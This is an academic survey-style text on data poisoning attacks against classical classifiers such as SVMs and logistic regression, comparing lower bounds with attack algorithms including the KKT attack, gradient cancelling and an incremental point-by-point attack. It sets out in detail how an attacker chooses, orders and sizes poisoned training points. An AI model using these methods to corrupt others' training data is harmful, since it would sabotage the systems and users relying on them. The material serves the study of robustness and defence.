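For the upper limit, Hanneke and colleagues also use voting, splitting the training set into about 7ηN parts and training one model on each. An attacker who replaces ηN examples can alter at most a seventh of the parts, so the vote can go wrong only where more than a third of the models would have been wrong without the attack. The share of such test points is at most a constant times d · η. A vote among linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier. If the learner has to return a single linear classifier, the best bound they prove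 grows with d³ · η.

The learner's guarantee is weaker if even the best classifier in the family makes errors. Hanneke and colleagues show that a deterministic learner then cannot guarantee an error below about twice that classifier's. To see why, suppose the learner sees N coin flips and has to predict one more, whose result the attacker already knows. As the coin's bias moves from tails to heads, the learner's usual prediction must switch from tails to heads. At the bias where it switches, the attacker can almost always get either prediction by changing on the order of √N flips (up to logarithmic factors). The attacker picks the wrong prediction, so a learner that could have been right about half the time is nearly always wrong.

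Choosing the classifier at random removes this weakness. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) use a learner that picks each classifier with a probability that decreases exponentially with its errors on the training data, so changing a few examples shifts the probabilities only slightly. They prove that the best achievable error exceeds that of the best classifier by √(d · η), up to logarithmic factors.

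The square root also comes from the coin. A learner that does well on clean data must predict heads with probability near 0 when the coin's bias is 1/2 − √η and near 1 when it is 1/2 + √η. Somewhere between those biases, the probability must rise by an amount on the order of √η while the bias changes by only about η, and the attacker's budget allows a change of that size.

The two rates differ widely when η is small. With d = 10 and one example in 10,000 replaced, d · η is 0.1 per cent and √(d · η) is about 3 per cent, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both rates describe the worst distribution for each family of classifiers, so a learner may do much better on a particular data set. Unlike the voting guarantee, they don't give a count for any one test point.

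### Learners that add noise

Differential privacy gives a lower bound on the number of poisoned points needed, whether the attacker wants a named model or a particular behaviour. A learner with privacy parameter ε (unrelated to the ε of ε-close models) adds random noise so that changing one training example multiplies the probability of any set of resulting models by at most e^ε. After k changes, the factor is at most e^(kε).

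In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) score an attack by how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal. The score may be the squared distance to a target model, or the loss on test points that carry the attacker's chosen labels. If the learner is ε-differentially private and the score is never negative, k changes to the training data can reduce the expected score by a factor of at most e^(kε), so reducing it by a factor F takes at least (1/ε) · ln F changes. With ε = 0.1, halving the expected score takes at least 7 changes and reducing it a hundredfold takes at least 47. Likewise, if a learner trained on clean data mislabels a given input 1 per cent of the time, raising that to 50 per cent takes at least 40 changes.

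The size of the training set does not appear in the formula, so the bound is useful only when the attacker can change few examples relative to 1/ε. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues let an attacker change 100 of 1,598 wine records with ε = 1. The bound allows the cost to fall by a factor of e^100, which is too loose to rule out anything of interest. In all their experiments, the attacks lowered the cost by less than the bound allows. They suggest that either the bound ignores how the particular learner works or the attacks are not strong enough.

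### What counts as one change

The same tampering can count as one change under one result and two under another.

| Result | One added example | One removed example | One changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bounds for a named model | 1 | not permitted | not permitted |
| Gupta and colleagues | not permitted | not permitted | 1 |
| Levine and Feizi, main version | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Levine and Feizi, labels only | not permitted | not permitted | 1 |
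| Wang and colleagues, conjecture | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hanneke and colleagues; Chornomaz and colleagues | not permitted | not permitted | 1 |
| Ma and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The guarantees of Levine and Feizi's main version and of Ma and colleagues apply directly to an attacker who can only add points. Guarantees against replacement also apply, with η equal to n/(N + n), because adding n poisoning points to N clean points gives a training set that an attacker could also get by replacing n examples in a clean set of N + n. The label-only results do not apply to this attacker. In the running example, changing 41 labels reverses the predictions, but an attacker who can only add points with signed features between −1 and 1 needs 81.

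## Why many attacks need the number of points beforehand

Many published attacks take n as an input, along with the clean data and the attacker's goal, and return exactly n poisoned points. Suya and colleagues object that attackers often do not know this number in practice. For instance, someone who plants examples on public web pages cannot be sure how many a data collector will pick up.

### Two nested optimisations

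Researchers usually write an objective-driven attack as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is training, and the outer problem is the attacker's search for points that make the trained model as bad as possible. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write it in essentially this form:

maximise L(θ\*; V) over the poisoning set P, where θ\* minimises L(θ; clean set and P together).

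Here L is the total loss, and V is a separate set of examples on which the attacker measures the damage. The size of P is a fixed fraction of the clean set. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that targeted attacks have the same form, except that the outer problem becomes a minimisation.

The number of poisoning points, n, determines the number of unknowns in the outer problem and the weights in the inner problem. If the attacker keeps the labels fixed and chooses d features for each point, the outer problem has n · d unknowns, which is about 1.36 million for 1,737 digit images of 784 pixels. In the inner problem, training minimises an average over N + n examples, so each poisoning point has weight 1/(N + n).

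To improve a point, the attacker needs to know how the trained model would change if the point moved slightly. For a smooth loss this follows from the zero-gradient condition. Moving the point by a small amount dx changes the gradient at θ\* by M · dx, where M contains the second derivatives of that point's loss with respect to the features and the parameters. The parameters then have to shift until the total gradient is zero again:

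dθ = −H⁻¹ · M · dx.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training objective with respect to the parameters. Combining dθ with the gradient of the loss on V gives the direction in which to move the point. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) uses this kind of implicit derivative to attack SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression.

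H sums over all N + n examples, so the best move for one point depends on the number and positions of the other poisoning points. Changing n changes all the derivatives, so positions that were optimal may no longer be optimal.

Some of these attacks adjust one point at a time, but the poisoning set has its full size from the start. The attack in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) makes several passes over the set, adjusting each point while holding the others fixed. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) describes earlier attacks that keep revising every point in turn until the objective stops changing noticeably. The algorithm in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) takes as input the number of poisoning points and the clean examples they will replace.

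The number of unknowns does not have to grow with n. Lu, Kamath and Yu train a separate neural network to generate tens of thousands of poisoning points at once, and the attacker adjusts only that network's parameters. Their algorithm still takes the poisoning fraction as an input, because the effect of the generated points on training depends on how many there are.

### The KKT attack

An attacker with a target model already knows the trained parameters, so they can skip the inner problem. The KKT attack of Koh and colleagues does this by finding poisoning points whose gradients at the target cancel those of the clean data and the penalty. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which extend the zero-gradient condition to problems with constraints.

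Koh and colleagues made this search much smaller by proving that two distinct points, one for each label, can replace any poisoning set if the loss is a two-class margin loss. For hinge loss, ignoring the penalty, the argument starts with any poisoning set that produces the target.

1. Points with a margin above 1 under the target have zero gradient, so the attacker can drop them.
2. A point with a margin below 1 has the gradient −y · x. If k such points have the label +1, their gradients add up to minus the sum of their features.
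3. Replace these k points with k copies of their average. The sum is unchanged, and the average also has a margin below 1, because the margin is a linear function of the features.
4. Do the same for the points with the label −1.

The average has to be a valid input. Averaging pixel values between 0 and 1 gives valid pixel values, but averaging several lists of word counts may give fractions, which are not valid counts.

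Under logistic loss the points have different slopes, so the average must be weighted. The i-th point's weight is sᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)), the size of the slope at its margin mᵢ. Copies of the weighted average reproduce the total gradient, and the number needed is the sum of the sᵢ divided by the size of the slope at the weighted average's margin. This number is never more than k, because s · log((1 − s)/s) is a concave function of s. If it is fractional, the attacker has to round up and adjust the copies' position.

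With two positions x₊ and x₋, and n₊ and n₋ copies of each, the attack on an SVM minimises

‖N · g_c + (N + n) · C · θₚ − n₊ · x₊ + n₋ · x₋‖²

while keeping both margins at 1 or below. As before, g_c is the average clean gradient at the target θₚ. For any fixed split of n into n₊ and n₋ this is a convex problem, and Koh and colleagues try a range of splits. On the digit images there are 1,568 unknown pixel values, however large n is.

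The two-point result reduces the number of positions but not the number of training examples, as the 227 identical points in the running example show. It also doesn't establish whether a set smaller than the original would work. The digit target with about 5 per cent error came from 6,510 label-flipped copies, so no more than 6,510 copies of two points are needed to produce it. Suya and colleagues ran the KKT attack on this target with at most 1,737 points. They believe the attack often fails to converge to its target because it tries to match the target exactly with far fewer points, which may be impossible. With logistic regression, the search may end at a poor solution even when n is large enough, because the slopes change as the points move, which makes the objective non-convex.

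### Gradient cancelling

Lu and colleagues refined the KKT attack into an algorithm called gradient cancelling, which works with any differentiable loss and lets all n points take different positions.

1. Fix the target and the poisoning ratio n/N, and compute the clean gradient g_c at the target.
2. Start with n examples drawn at random from the clean set.
3. Compute g_p, the average gradient of the poisoning points at the target, and the remainder r = g_c + (n/N) · g_p.
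4. Move every poisoning point a small step in the direction that reduces ½‖r‖².
5. If a point leaves the permitted range, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, move it back to the nearest permitted position. Then return to step 3.

The target never changes, so the attacker does not have to retrain the model during the search. In their experiments, Lu and colleagues changed only the features and ran 1,000 rounds.

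All the points share the same remainder, so they all stop moving once it reaches zero, wherever they are. Nothing in the objective favours solutions in which each point contributes as much as it can. The search may therefore find n points that work even when fewer would be enough.

Lu and colleagues also describe a version that builds the poisoning set gradually. It replaces the n equal points with a weighted mixture of examples, which makes the problem convex. In each round, the attacker finds the example whose gradient best opposes the remainder, adds it to the mixture and scales down the weights of the others. After t rounds, the mixture contains at most t + 1 distinct examples.

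Even this version needs n/N from the start, because the ratio appears in the remainder. The rounds change only how the mixture divides a fixed total weight. The attacker must also convert the final weights into whole training examples, which is why Lu and colleagues preferred equally weighted points for their main algorithm.

### What a wrong guess costs

In the running example, the gradients of the poisoning points must sum to 63.1 for training to return w = −1. If the attacker plans for 400 points, each must contribute only 0.158. A point contributes this much if its signed feature is −0.39 or −2.83.

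If gradient cancelling starts with all 400 points at the same position above −1.28, which includes both positions in the clean data, the points end up at −0.39. If they start below −1.28, they end up at −2.83. Adding all 400 points from either set to the training data produces w = −1, but the two sets give different results if only some of their points are added. The table compares these sets with one that has 227 well-placed points followed by 173 at zero.

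| Poisoning points, in the order added | Weight after 100 | Weight after 227 | Weight after 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at −0.39 | +0.74 | −0.13 | −1 |
| 400 at −2.83 | −0.52 | −0.81 | −1 |
| 227 at −1.21, then 173 at 0 | −0.34 | −1 | −1 |

An attacker who plans for 400 points at −0.39 but gets only 227 into the data ends up with a weight of about −0.13. This reverses the predictions, but the model gives the wrong label a probability of only 53 per cent, compared with 73 per cent at the target. With 100 points, the weight is still positive and every prediction is the same as before the attack. Missing points affect the set at −2.83 much less, but the attacker can't use that set if signed features have to lie between −1 and 1.

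If the guess is too low, the attack cannot reach its target, however the points are arranged. For example, 200 points can supply at most 55.7, which limits the weight to about −0.91 at the lowest, even with a better optimiser. Gradient cancelling would push all 200 points to −1.28, where each contributes the most, and training would then return a weight of about −0.90.

In this example the low guess is easy to correct. If the attacker adds another 27 points at −1.28, the weight comes within 0.002 of −1. The high guess is harder to correct if at most 227 points will get into the training set, because the attacker then has to move all of them.

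Lu and colleagues saw the same failure below the threshold on their data set of three clean points, where τ is about 0.66. At a ratio of 0.52, the remainder did not reach zero at any learning rate they tried. They then divided the target's parameters by 1.1, which lowered τ to about 0.51, and the remainder went to zero immediately. An attacker who cannot add more points may therefore do better with a slightly less extreme target.

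### Whether the budget has to be fixed

Changing the number of poisoned points in the KKT attack means solving the whole problem again. Suya and colleagues did not know in advance how many points the attack would need, so they first ran their own attack, which adds points one at a time, until the resulting classifier was close enough to the target. They then ran the KKT attack with 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the number of points their own attack had used, because testing many more sizes was infeasible.

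An attacker can find a sufficient number of points without testing every size. Each target has a single threshold, apart from small effects of rounding, so the attacker can halve the range after each run. If the threshold lies between 1 and 6,510, this takes at most 13 runs. The method works only if each run shows clearly whether n was large enough. Lu and colleagues found that gradient cancelling has more trouble converging as the number of dimensions grows, so a remainder above zero can mean either that n was too small or that the search had not finished.

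A single poisoning set can also contain solutions for many budgets. In the running example, a point with a signed feature of 0 has zero gradient at every weight, so it has no effect on training. The last set in the table therefore contains a solution for every budget from 227 to 400. The full set solves the 400-point problem with a remainder of zero, but gradient cancelling does not favor it over 400 points at −0.39. The search method, not the poisoning problem, requires n to be fixed in advance.

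Padding is harder for models with a bias term or a penalty that training applies once per example, because a point with all features at zero still affects the bias or adds to the penalty. Adding a copy of every example in the mixed data, clean and poisoned, works for any loss or penalty, so the 227 poisoned points can become 554.

Knowing the budget helps an attacker who wants the lowest possible weight rather than a particular one. The best position is about −1.28 for 227 points but −0.64 for 561, which is enough points to reach a weight of −2. If the attacker places 227 points at −1.28 and then learns that another 334 will get into the training set, the weight reaches only about −1.83, even with the best positions for the new points. The two optimal sets have no points in common, so an attacker who learns the budget late can't reach the lowest weight but can still achieve most of the possible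 reduction.

Lower bounds can narrow the choice of n before the attacker runs anything. In the running example, they rule out every budget below 227. Lu and colleagues also suggest applying their threshold to finished poisoning sets. If the induced model's threshold is far below the number of points used, the set is wasteful, and gradient cancelling may find a smaller one. By this test, 173 of the 400 points at −0.39 are unnecessary.

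However, only a proved threshold can show that a budget is too small. Lu and colleagues report a threshold of 2.33 for a logistic regression model on the ten digits, but their 2022 attack had already produced that model at a ratio of 1. The proved constant for ten classes lowers the threshold to about 0.59, which is consistent with the attack.

### Comparing attacks

Experimenters also fix n so that they can compare attacks fairly. If one attack uses more points than another, a difference in damage may come from the extra points and not from the method. Each attack should also build its set for the budget being tested. Gradient cancelling can bring the weight to −1 with 227 points if its points are chosen for that budget from the start, so cutting the 400 points at −0.39 down to 227 would make it look far weaker than it is.

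A fair comparison across experiments needs both n and N, not just the percentage of points poisoned. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-created the original tests of four attacks that alter training images. One test used 5 poisoned images in a training set of 500, and another used 500 in the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000. Both budgets are 1 per cent, but the counts differ by a factor of 100. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an attack's success rate can depend strongly on the size of the data set even when the poisoned percentage stays the same.

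## Choosing points one at a time

Suya and colleagues build the poisoning set one point at a time, so the attacker can decide when to stop during the attack instead of fixing the number of poisoned points in advance. The attacker still needs the clean set and a target model.

### The algorithm

The attacker starts with an empty poisoning set and repeats three steps.

1. Train on the clean set and the poisoning points chosen so far, with the model builder's own loss and penalty. The result is the current model.
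2. Search all possible examples for the one on which the current model's loss exceeds the target's by the most.
3. Add that example to the poisoning set and return to step 1.

Step 2 finds an example that the target fits well and the current model fits badly. Once this example is in the training data, fitting it badly raises the training objective, so retraining shifts the parameters towards models that fit it better. The loss difference at the example is the loss-based distance D from the current model to the target, so the attacker knows this distance in every round.

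Suya and colleagues list three rules for stopping:

- The attacker has added a set number of points.
- The current model is ε-close to the target, for an ε chosen beforehand.
- The current model meets a requirement on its accuracy, such as mislabelling everyone in a chosen group.

The first rule uses a poisoning budget, which determines when the loop ends but not which points the attacker chooses. Each point depends only on the clean data, the target and the points before it, so the first 50 points are the same whether the attacker then adds ten more or ten thousand. The attacker also knows which model those 50 points produce, because the next round begins by training it. A single run therefore produces an attack for every budget up to the one it was given, whereas the KKT attack needs a new run for each budget.

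This holds only for the first n points in the sequence. If a data collector picks up a random half of the points, the attacker won't have computed the resulting model. An attacker who expects to be stopped early should therefore plant the points in sequence order. The order in which the model builder later trains on them doesn't matter, and Suya and colleagues assume that the builder shuffles the data.

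### The running example

Suppose again that signed features must lie between −1 and 1 and the attacker wants w = −1. As long as the current weight is above −1, the largest loss difference is at a signed feature of −1, so the attacker adds that same example in every round. After n rounds the training set has 90 points at +1 and 10 + n at −1, and training returns

w = ln(90/(10 + n)).

The weight starts at ln 9, reaches 0 at n = 80 and passes −1 at the 235th point. The minimum for this target is also 235 points. The table shows where different stopping rules would end the attack.

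| Stopping rule | Points added | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction reversed | 81 | −0.011 |
| 0.1-close to the target | 166 | −0.67 |
| 0.01-close | 226 | −0.96 |
| 0.001-close | 234 | −0.997 |

An attacker who has to stop after 100 points gets a weight of −0.20, and one who stops after 227 gets −0.97. At both counts, the weight is much closer to the target than it is with the 400 points at −0.39 from the previous section.

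The sequence is not always the shortest possible. If signed features can range from −10 to 10, the attacker places the first nine points at −10, because the loss difference is largest there until the weight becomes negative. Reversing every prediction takes only those nine points, compared with 63 at −1.28. But the target fits a point at −10 so well that the nine contribute only 0.004 of the 63.1 needed to hold the weight at −1. The attacker therefore needs at least 236 points to bring the weight to −1, while the minimum is 227.

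### Training as follow-the-leader

The proof that the attack converges comes from online learning. In each round of online learning, a learner picks a model, then sees a loss function and incurs the model's loss under that function. The learner's regret after several rounds is its total loss minus the lowest total loss that any single model would have had over the same rounds.

One simple strategy is follow-the-leader, which picks the model with the lowest total loss over all earlier rounds. In the poisoning attack, the model builder's training procedure is the learner and the attacker chooses the loss functions, so retraining on all the data so far is follow-the-leader.

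Let θ₁ be the clean model θ_c, and let θⱼ be the model trained on the clean set and the first j − 1 poisoning points. As in the lower bound, f is the loss on one example plus C · R(θ), E(θ) is the target's excess over θ on the clean data, and G(θ) is the largest possible value of f(θ) − f(θₚ) on one example. The proof has five steps.

1. Treat the clean data as an opening round whose loss is the sum of f over the clean points, and each poisoning point as one further round with loss f.
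2. Let α(T) be an upper limit on the regret after T poisoning points. The target cannot have a lower total loss than the best model in hindsight, so the total loss of the trained models exceeds the target's total by at most α(T).
3. In the opening round, the clean model's loss is lower than the target's by E(θ_c). In round j, the loss of θⱼ is higher than the target's by G(θⱼ), because the attacker chose the example with the largest difference. Therefore

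G(θ₁) + … + G(θ_T) ≤ E(θ_c) + α(T).

4. The smallest of T numbers is at most their average, so at least one of the T models has G(θⱼ) ≤ [E(θ_c) + α(T)]/T.
5. For a suitable target, G(θ) is at least γ · D(θ, θₚ), where γ is a positive constant. That model is therefore ε-close to the target, with

ε = [E(θ_c) + α(T)] / (γ · T).

If α(T) grows more slowly than T, ε goes to zero. The attack succeeds because training has low regret, so the trained models do almost as well as the target on the attacker's examples, even though the attacker keeps choosing those where they do worst relative to the target.

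### Why the regret stays small

Suya and colleagues take their limit on the regret from McMahan's *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014). If the penalty is half the squared length of θ, and no gradient of f is longer than B, the limit is

α(T) = (B²/2C) · (1 + ln T).

The logarithm arises because each new point changes a larger training set less. The regret of follow-the-leader is the sum of the amounts by which retraining after each added point lowers the total objective. Retraining on N + j examples lowers it by at most B²/(2C(N + j)). Adding these terms gives a limit of (B²/2C) · ln(1 + T/N), which is smaller than the one above because the clean data already limit how much the model changes. *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (2012) also derives a logarithmic limit from the stability of the learner's choices, with a constant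 four times as large.

This argument depends on the penalty. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) notes that follow-the-leader's regret can grow in proportion to T when the losses are linear. Suppose the learner picks a number w between −1 and 1, and the losses are w/2, −w, w, −w and so on. The total after each round is w/2 or −w/2, so the leader alternates between −1 and 1, and the learner's loss is 1 in every round after the first. Staying at 0 would have given a total loss of 0. If each round also includes a penalty of (C/2) · w², the leader after t rounds is only 1/(2Ct) from 0 once t is large enough. The learner's losses then shrink like 1/t, and their sum grows like ln T.

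Suya and colleagues warn that if neither the loss nor the penalty is strongly convex, the weights can change drastically from one round to the next and the attack may not converge. In the running example, with hinge loss and no penalty, the weight jumps from 1 after 79 points to −1 after 81, which happens to be the target.

### Which targets qualify

Step 5 depends on how G, which includes the penalty, relates to D, which doesn't. If a model's penalty is at least as large as the target's, G is at least D. If its penalty is smaller, G is less than D by the difference in penalties, but it is always at least γD.

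In the 2020 preprint, the target only had to be attainable at the penalty strength C that the model builder uses. That makes G positive for every other attainable model, but the fraction G/D could still come arbitrarily close to zero, and then no positive γ exists. The published version rules this out by requiring the target to still be attainable at a slightly higher strength, C · (1 + δ), which makes γ at least δ/(1 + δ). For example, if the target is still attainable with a 10 per cent stronger penalty, γ is at least 1/11.

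For an SVM with unrestricted features, Suya and colleagues calculate that γ is at least 1 − 2C · R(θₚ), which is 1 − C‖θₚ‖² for the squared penalty. With C = 0.01 and a target of length 5, γ is at least 0.75. At length 10 the bound falls to zero, and the penalty alone makes any longer target unattainable.

### The best model and the last one

The theorem guarantees that at least one of the first T models is close to the target, but not that the last one is. In the running example, the distance to the target is 0.0007 after 234 points and 0.0011 after 235, when the weight has just passed −1. The attacker next chooses a point at +1, which brings the weight back to −0.990 and raises the distance to 0.0026. To avoid this problem, an attacker can record the distance after each point and use only the points up to where it was smallest.

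A weaker guarantee for the last model follows from the same inequalities. After T points, the target's objective on the mixed data exceeds the lowest possible value by at most E(θ_c) + α(T). With the squared penalty, the objective rises from its minimum by at least (N + T) · C/2 times the squared distance in parameters. The model trained on all T poisoning points is therefore no further from the target than

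√( 2 · [E(θ_c) + α(T)] / (C · (N + T)) ).

This shrinks like √((log T)/T), which is much slower than (log T)/T.

The abstract of the 2020 preprint also gives a slower rate than the paper's theorem. In the abstract, the distance to the target is inversely proportional to √T, where T is the number of poisoning points, whereas the theorem gives (log T)/T. At 10,000 points, 1/√T is 0.01 and (ln T)/T is about 0.0009. The published version's abstract omits the square-root rate.

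The theorem also differs from its proof. In the main text, the numerator of ε contains only the regret and the difference between the two clean losses, L(θₚ) − L(θ_c). The last line of the appendix proof adds N · C · (R(θₚ) − R(θ_c)), which is part of E(θ_c). If the target has a larger penalty than the clean model, the main-text formula gives a smaller distance than the proof supports. On the 13,007 digit images, with C = 0.01 and a target whose R is higher by 1, the missing term is about 130. It doesn't depend on T, so it doesn't change the rate.

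### An upper bound on the number of points

Solving for T gives a number of points that is certain to be enough. Some initial part of the sequence produces an ε-close model once

T ≥ [E(θ_c) + α(T)] / (γ · ε).

T appears on both sides, but the right side grows only logarithmically, so some T always satisfies the inequality.

For any comparison model θ, exact reproduction takes at least E(θ)/G(θ) points. Both this lower bound and the upper bound divide an excess by the amount that one point cancels. The lower bound uses the most that any point could cancel against θ. The upper bound uses γ · ε, the least that each of the attack's points cancels while no model is yet ε-close. It also uses the clean model's excess, which is the largest, and adds the regret because retraining restores some of the excess after each point. As ε goes to zero, the upper bound becomes infinite, so it cannot show how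 many points are enough to reproduce the target exactly.

The upper bound is very loose in the running example. The target's excess over the clean model is 88.8, the regret over 235 points is about 1.0, and γ is 1 because there is no penalty. So the theorem guarantees a model within 89.8/235 = 0.38 of the target, but the attack gets within 0.0007. The formula requires about 900 points to guarantee a distance of 0.1, while the attack reaches that distance with 166.

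The guarantee is loose mostly because it averages over all the rounds, and the distance is almost 2 in the first round and falls steadily after that. The attacker can get a better guarantee by treating the mixed data partway through the attack as a new clean set. After 200 points, the target's remaining excess is 0.72, and applying the theorem to the next 35 rounds guarantees a distance of about 0.021.

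On real data, the general regret limit can be even looser. A digit image has 784 pixels between 0 and 1, so a hinge-loss gradient can be as long as 28. With C = 0.01, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the regret alone would raise the upper bound to nearly 2 million points, even with the smaller limit that accounts for the clean data. Suya and colleagues got this close to their digit targets with between 1,340 and 6,762 points. In their conclusion, they describe the attack itself as the upper bound. The number of points in a successful run is a much tighter bound, but the attacker only learns it by running the attack.

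The formula is also why Suya and colleagues prefer targets with a low loss on the clean data, but the reduction in points is far from proportional to the reduction in loss. For SVM targets with about 15 per cent error on the digits, the refined recipe lowered the clean loss by 14 per cent and the number of points needed to come within 0.1 by 53 per cent, from 6,762 to 3,206.

### What the attack requires

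The attacker must know the clean data to train the current model. In the running example, suppose the attacker believes that 90 clean points are at +1, but there are really 95. The attacker still chooses the right points, all at −1, but stops at 235 points, with a true weight of −0.93, instead of continuing to 254. The attacker therefore benefits from not needing a budget in advance only if they can tell when to stop.

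Training a new model for every point is slow, which is why Lu and colleagues call the attack "rather costly". One of two shortcuts suggested by Suya and colleagues is to add several copies of the chosen example in each round. On the digit images, adding two copies at a time roughly halved the running time, and the success rate fell by at most 0.7 per cent with a similar number of points. The convergence proof needs little change: with k copies per round, the limit on the regret becomes about k times as large, but the excess stays the same. In the running example, adding ten copies at a time would take the weight past −1 at 240 points instead of 235.

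The other shortcut replaces full retraining with online gradient descent, which takes one small step per round. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* shows that online gradient descent has the same regret bound as full retraining for strongly convex losses. However, the convergence theorem then applies to the models these steps produce, not to the victim's model, which is trained to the minimum. The weaker guarantee for the last model still covers the victim's model, because its derivation uses only the regret.

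Under logistic loss, the local search in step 2 may miss the best example. Suya and colleagues only require that it always find some fixed fraction a of the largest difference. But when training includes a penalty, the constant γ becomes γ − (1 − a), so the proof works only if a is above 1 − γ. For an SVM-like value of γ = 0.75, a search that always finds half of the maximum would be good enough, but one that finds a fifth might not be.

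The guarantee also depends on convexity. When Suya and colleagues ran the attack on a three-layer network trained on the digits, the loss difference appeared to converge, but accuracy on the attacked digit fell by less than 2 per cent even at a poisoning ratio of 0.55. They suspect a mismatch between the loss function and the attacker's aim. They then restricted the search to real images given the wrong label, taken from a half of the data they had kept out of training, and the attack clearly outperformed random label flipping. Adding up to ten copies per round cut the running time by nearly 90 per cent with similar results. In these runs the attacker knew the network's starting weights. Without that knowledge the attack was weaker and its results varied widely, though it still did better than label flipping. On convolutional networks, which are designed for images, the attack was unstable.

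### The likeness to Frank–Wolfe

In their appendix, Lu and colleagues describe a gradual version of gradient cancelling that also adds one example per round. It uses the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to minimise a convex function over a convex set. In each round, the method approximates the function linearly, finds the corner of the set where the approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way towards that corner. When the set consists of all mixtures of possible examples, each corner is a single example.

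The incremental attack of Suya and colleagues is also a Frank–Wolfe method, applied to a different function, the target's excess per example. For any mixture of training data, this is the target's average penalised loss minus the lowest that any model achieves. It is a convex function of the mixture, and with a strongly convex penalty it is zero only when training returns the target. Its linear approximation is lowest at the example on which the current model's loss exceeds the target's by the most, which is the example that step 2 finds. Adding that example to N + n others gives it a weight of 1/(N + n + 1) and scales down the rest.

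Lu and colleagues instead apply the method to the squared length of the combined gradient at the target. This needs no retraining, although finding the best example is often a non-convex problem here too. Each update scales down the earlier poisoning points, with a step such as 2/(t + 2) in round t, but doesn't change the weight of the clean data, so the poisoning ratio stays fixed. In the incremental attack, each new point also reduces the clean data's share of the mixture, so the ratio rises until the attacker stops.

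The attacker has to fix a ratio first because of this choice of updates, not because of the gradients. An attacker could instead add whole examples one at a time, each time picking the one whose gradient at the target best opposes the total gradient so far, and stop when the total is close to zero. With signed features between −1 and 1, this produces the same 235 points at −1 in the running example, without training any models.

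## How close known attacks come to the lower bounds

The smallest number of poisoning points that produces a given model lies between the lower bound and the number a successful attack used. Suya and colleagues computed both numbers for nine SVM models on three data sets. Their attack used 12 to 16 per cent more points than the lower bound on one data set, and up to about twice as many on the other two.

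### Data sets and targets

Adult contains 15,682 income records with 57 features each. MNIST 1–7 contains 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, with 784 pixels each. Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, which a neural network converted into 2,048 features each.

On Adult, the attacker wanted the classifier to label every low-income person in a chosen group as high-income. Suya and colleagues sorted the records into 20 clusters and used the low-income members of three of them. They chose those three because the clean model classified all their low-income test records correctly. On the other two data sets, the attacker wanted more errors overall. The target classifiers had test errors of about 5, 10 and 15 per cent on the digits, and 10, 20 and 30 per cent on Dogfish.

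The attack added one point at a time until the induced model was ε-close to the target. ε was 0.01 on Adult, 0.1 on the digits and 2.0 on Dogfish. The table gives averages over four runs, whose results were nearly identical.

| SVM target | Points used | As % of clean set | Lower bound | Bound as % of points used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, group 1 | 1,866 | 11.9 | 1,667 | 89 |
| Adult, group 2 | 2,097 | 13.4 | 1,831 | 87 |
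| Adult, group 3 | 2,163 | 13.8 | 1,863 | 86 |
| Digits, 5% error | 1,737 | 13.4 | 874 | 50 |
| Digits, 10% error | 5,458 | 42.0 | 3,850 | 71 |
| Digits, 15% error | 6,192 | 47.6 | 4,904 | 79 |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 32 | 1.8 | 15 | 47 |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 89 | 4.9 | 45 | 51 |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 169 | 9.4 | 83 | 49 |

The counts in the table are not very reliable. In another experiment in the same paper, the attack took 2,170, 5,810 and 6,762 points to get equally close to what appear to be the same three target classifiers for digits. These counts are 6 to 25 per cent higher than those in the table, and the paper does not explain the difference.

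### Doing the same damage with fewer points than the bound

Each lower bound in the table applies only to the exact model that the attack induced, which is close to the original target but not identical to it. An attacker who only wants to cause the same damage can sometimes use fewer points than the bound by aiming for a different model.

Suya and colleagues did this on Adult, although they did not compare their results with the bounds. They looked for target models with a high loss on the chosen group but a fairly low loss on the whole clean set, and stopped the attack once the SVM misclassified the entire group. For three groups selected in the same way as before, this took 1,252, 1,268 and 1,179 points, all well below 1,667, the lowest of the Adult bounds.

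Choosing a better target also reduced the number of points needed on the digits. With the original 10 per cent target, the attack used 5,458 points to reduce test accuracy from 98.9 to 90.2 per cent, and the lower bound for the resulting model is 3,850 points. With the better target, about 1,950 points reduced accuracy to 88.6 per cent. The second attack could use fewer points than that lower bound without contradicting the theorem because it produced a different model.

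Suya and colleagues call their attack nearly optimal on Adult. It did produce those particular models with close to the fewest poisoned points possible, but getting the groups misclassified required far fewer.

### A wasteful attack or a loose bound

For the digit model with about 5 per cent error, the true minimum could be anywhere from 874 to 1,737 points. A minimum near 874 would mean that about half the attack's points were unnecessary, while one near 1,737 would mean that the attack was efficient and the search for comparison models was poor.

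Suya and colleagues think the attack is more likely to be at fault on the digits and Dogfish, because the computed bound peaks partway through the run. But even if a longer run would not raise the bound, it can be raised without further training by moving the comparison model from the peak part of the way towards the target, so that a fraction δ of the distance remains.

- The excess is a concave function of the comparison model and is zero at the target, so at least a fraction δ of it remains.
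- The offset is a convex function of the comparison model and is also zero at the target, so at most a fraction δ of it remains.

The ratio of excess to offset therefore cannot fall, and often rises. In the running example with unrestricted features, moving the comparison weight halfway from 0 to the target of −1 raises the bound from 75 to 154 points. A decline late in the run occurs only because the attack's later models approached the target from a less useful direction. It may therefore be possible to raise the published values with little computation.

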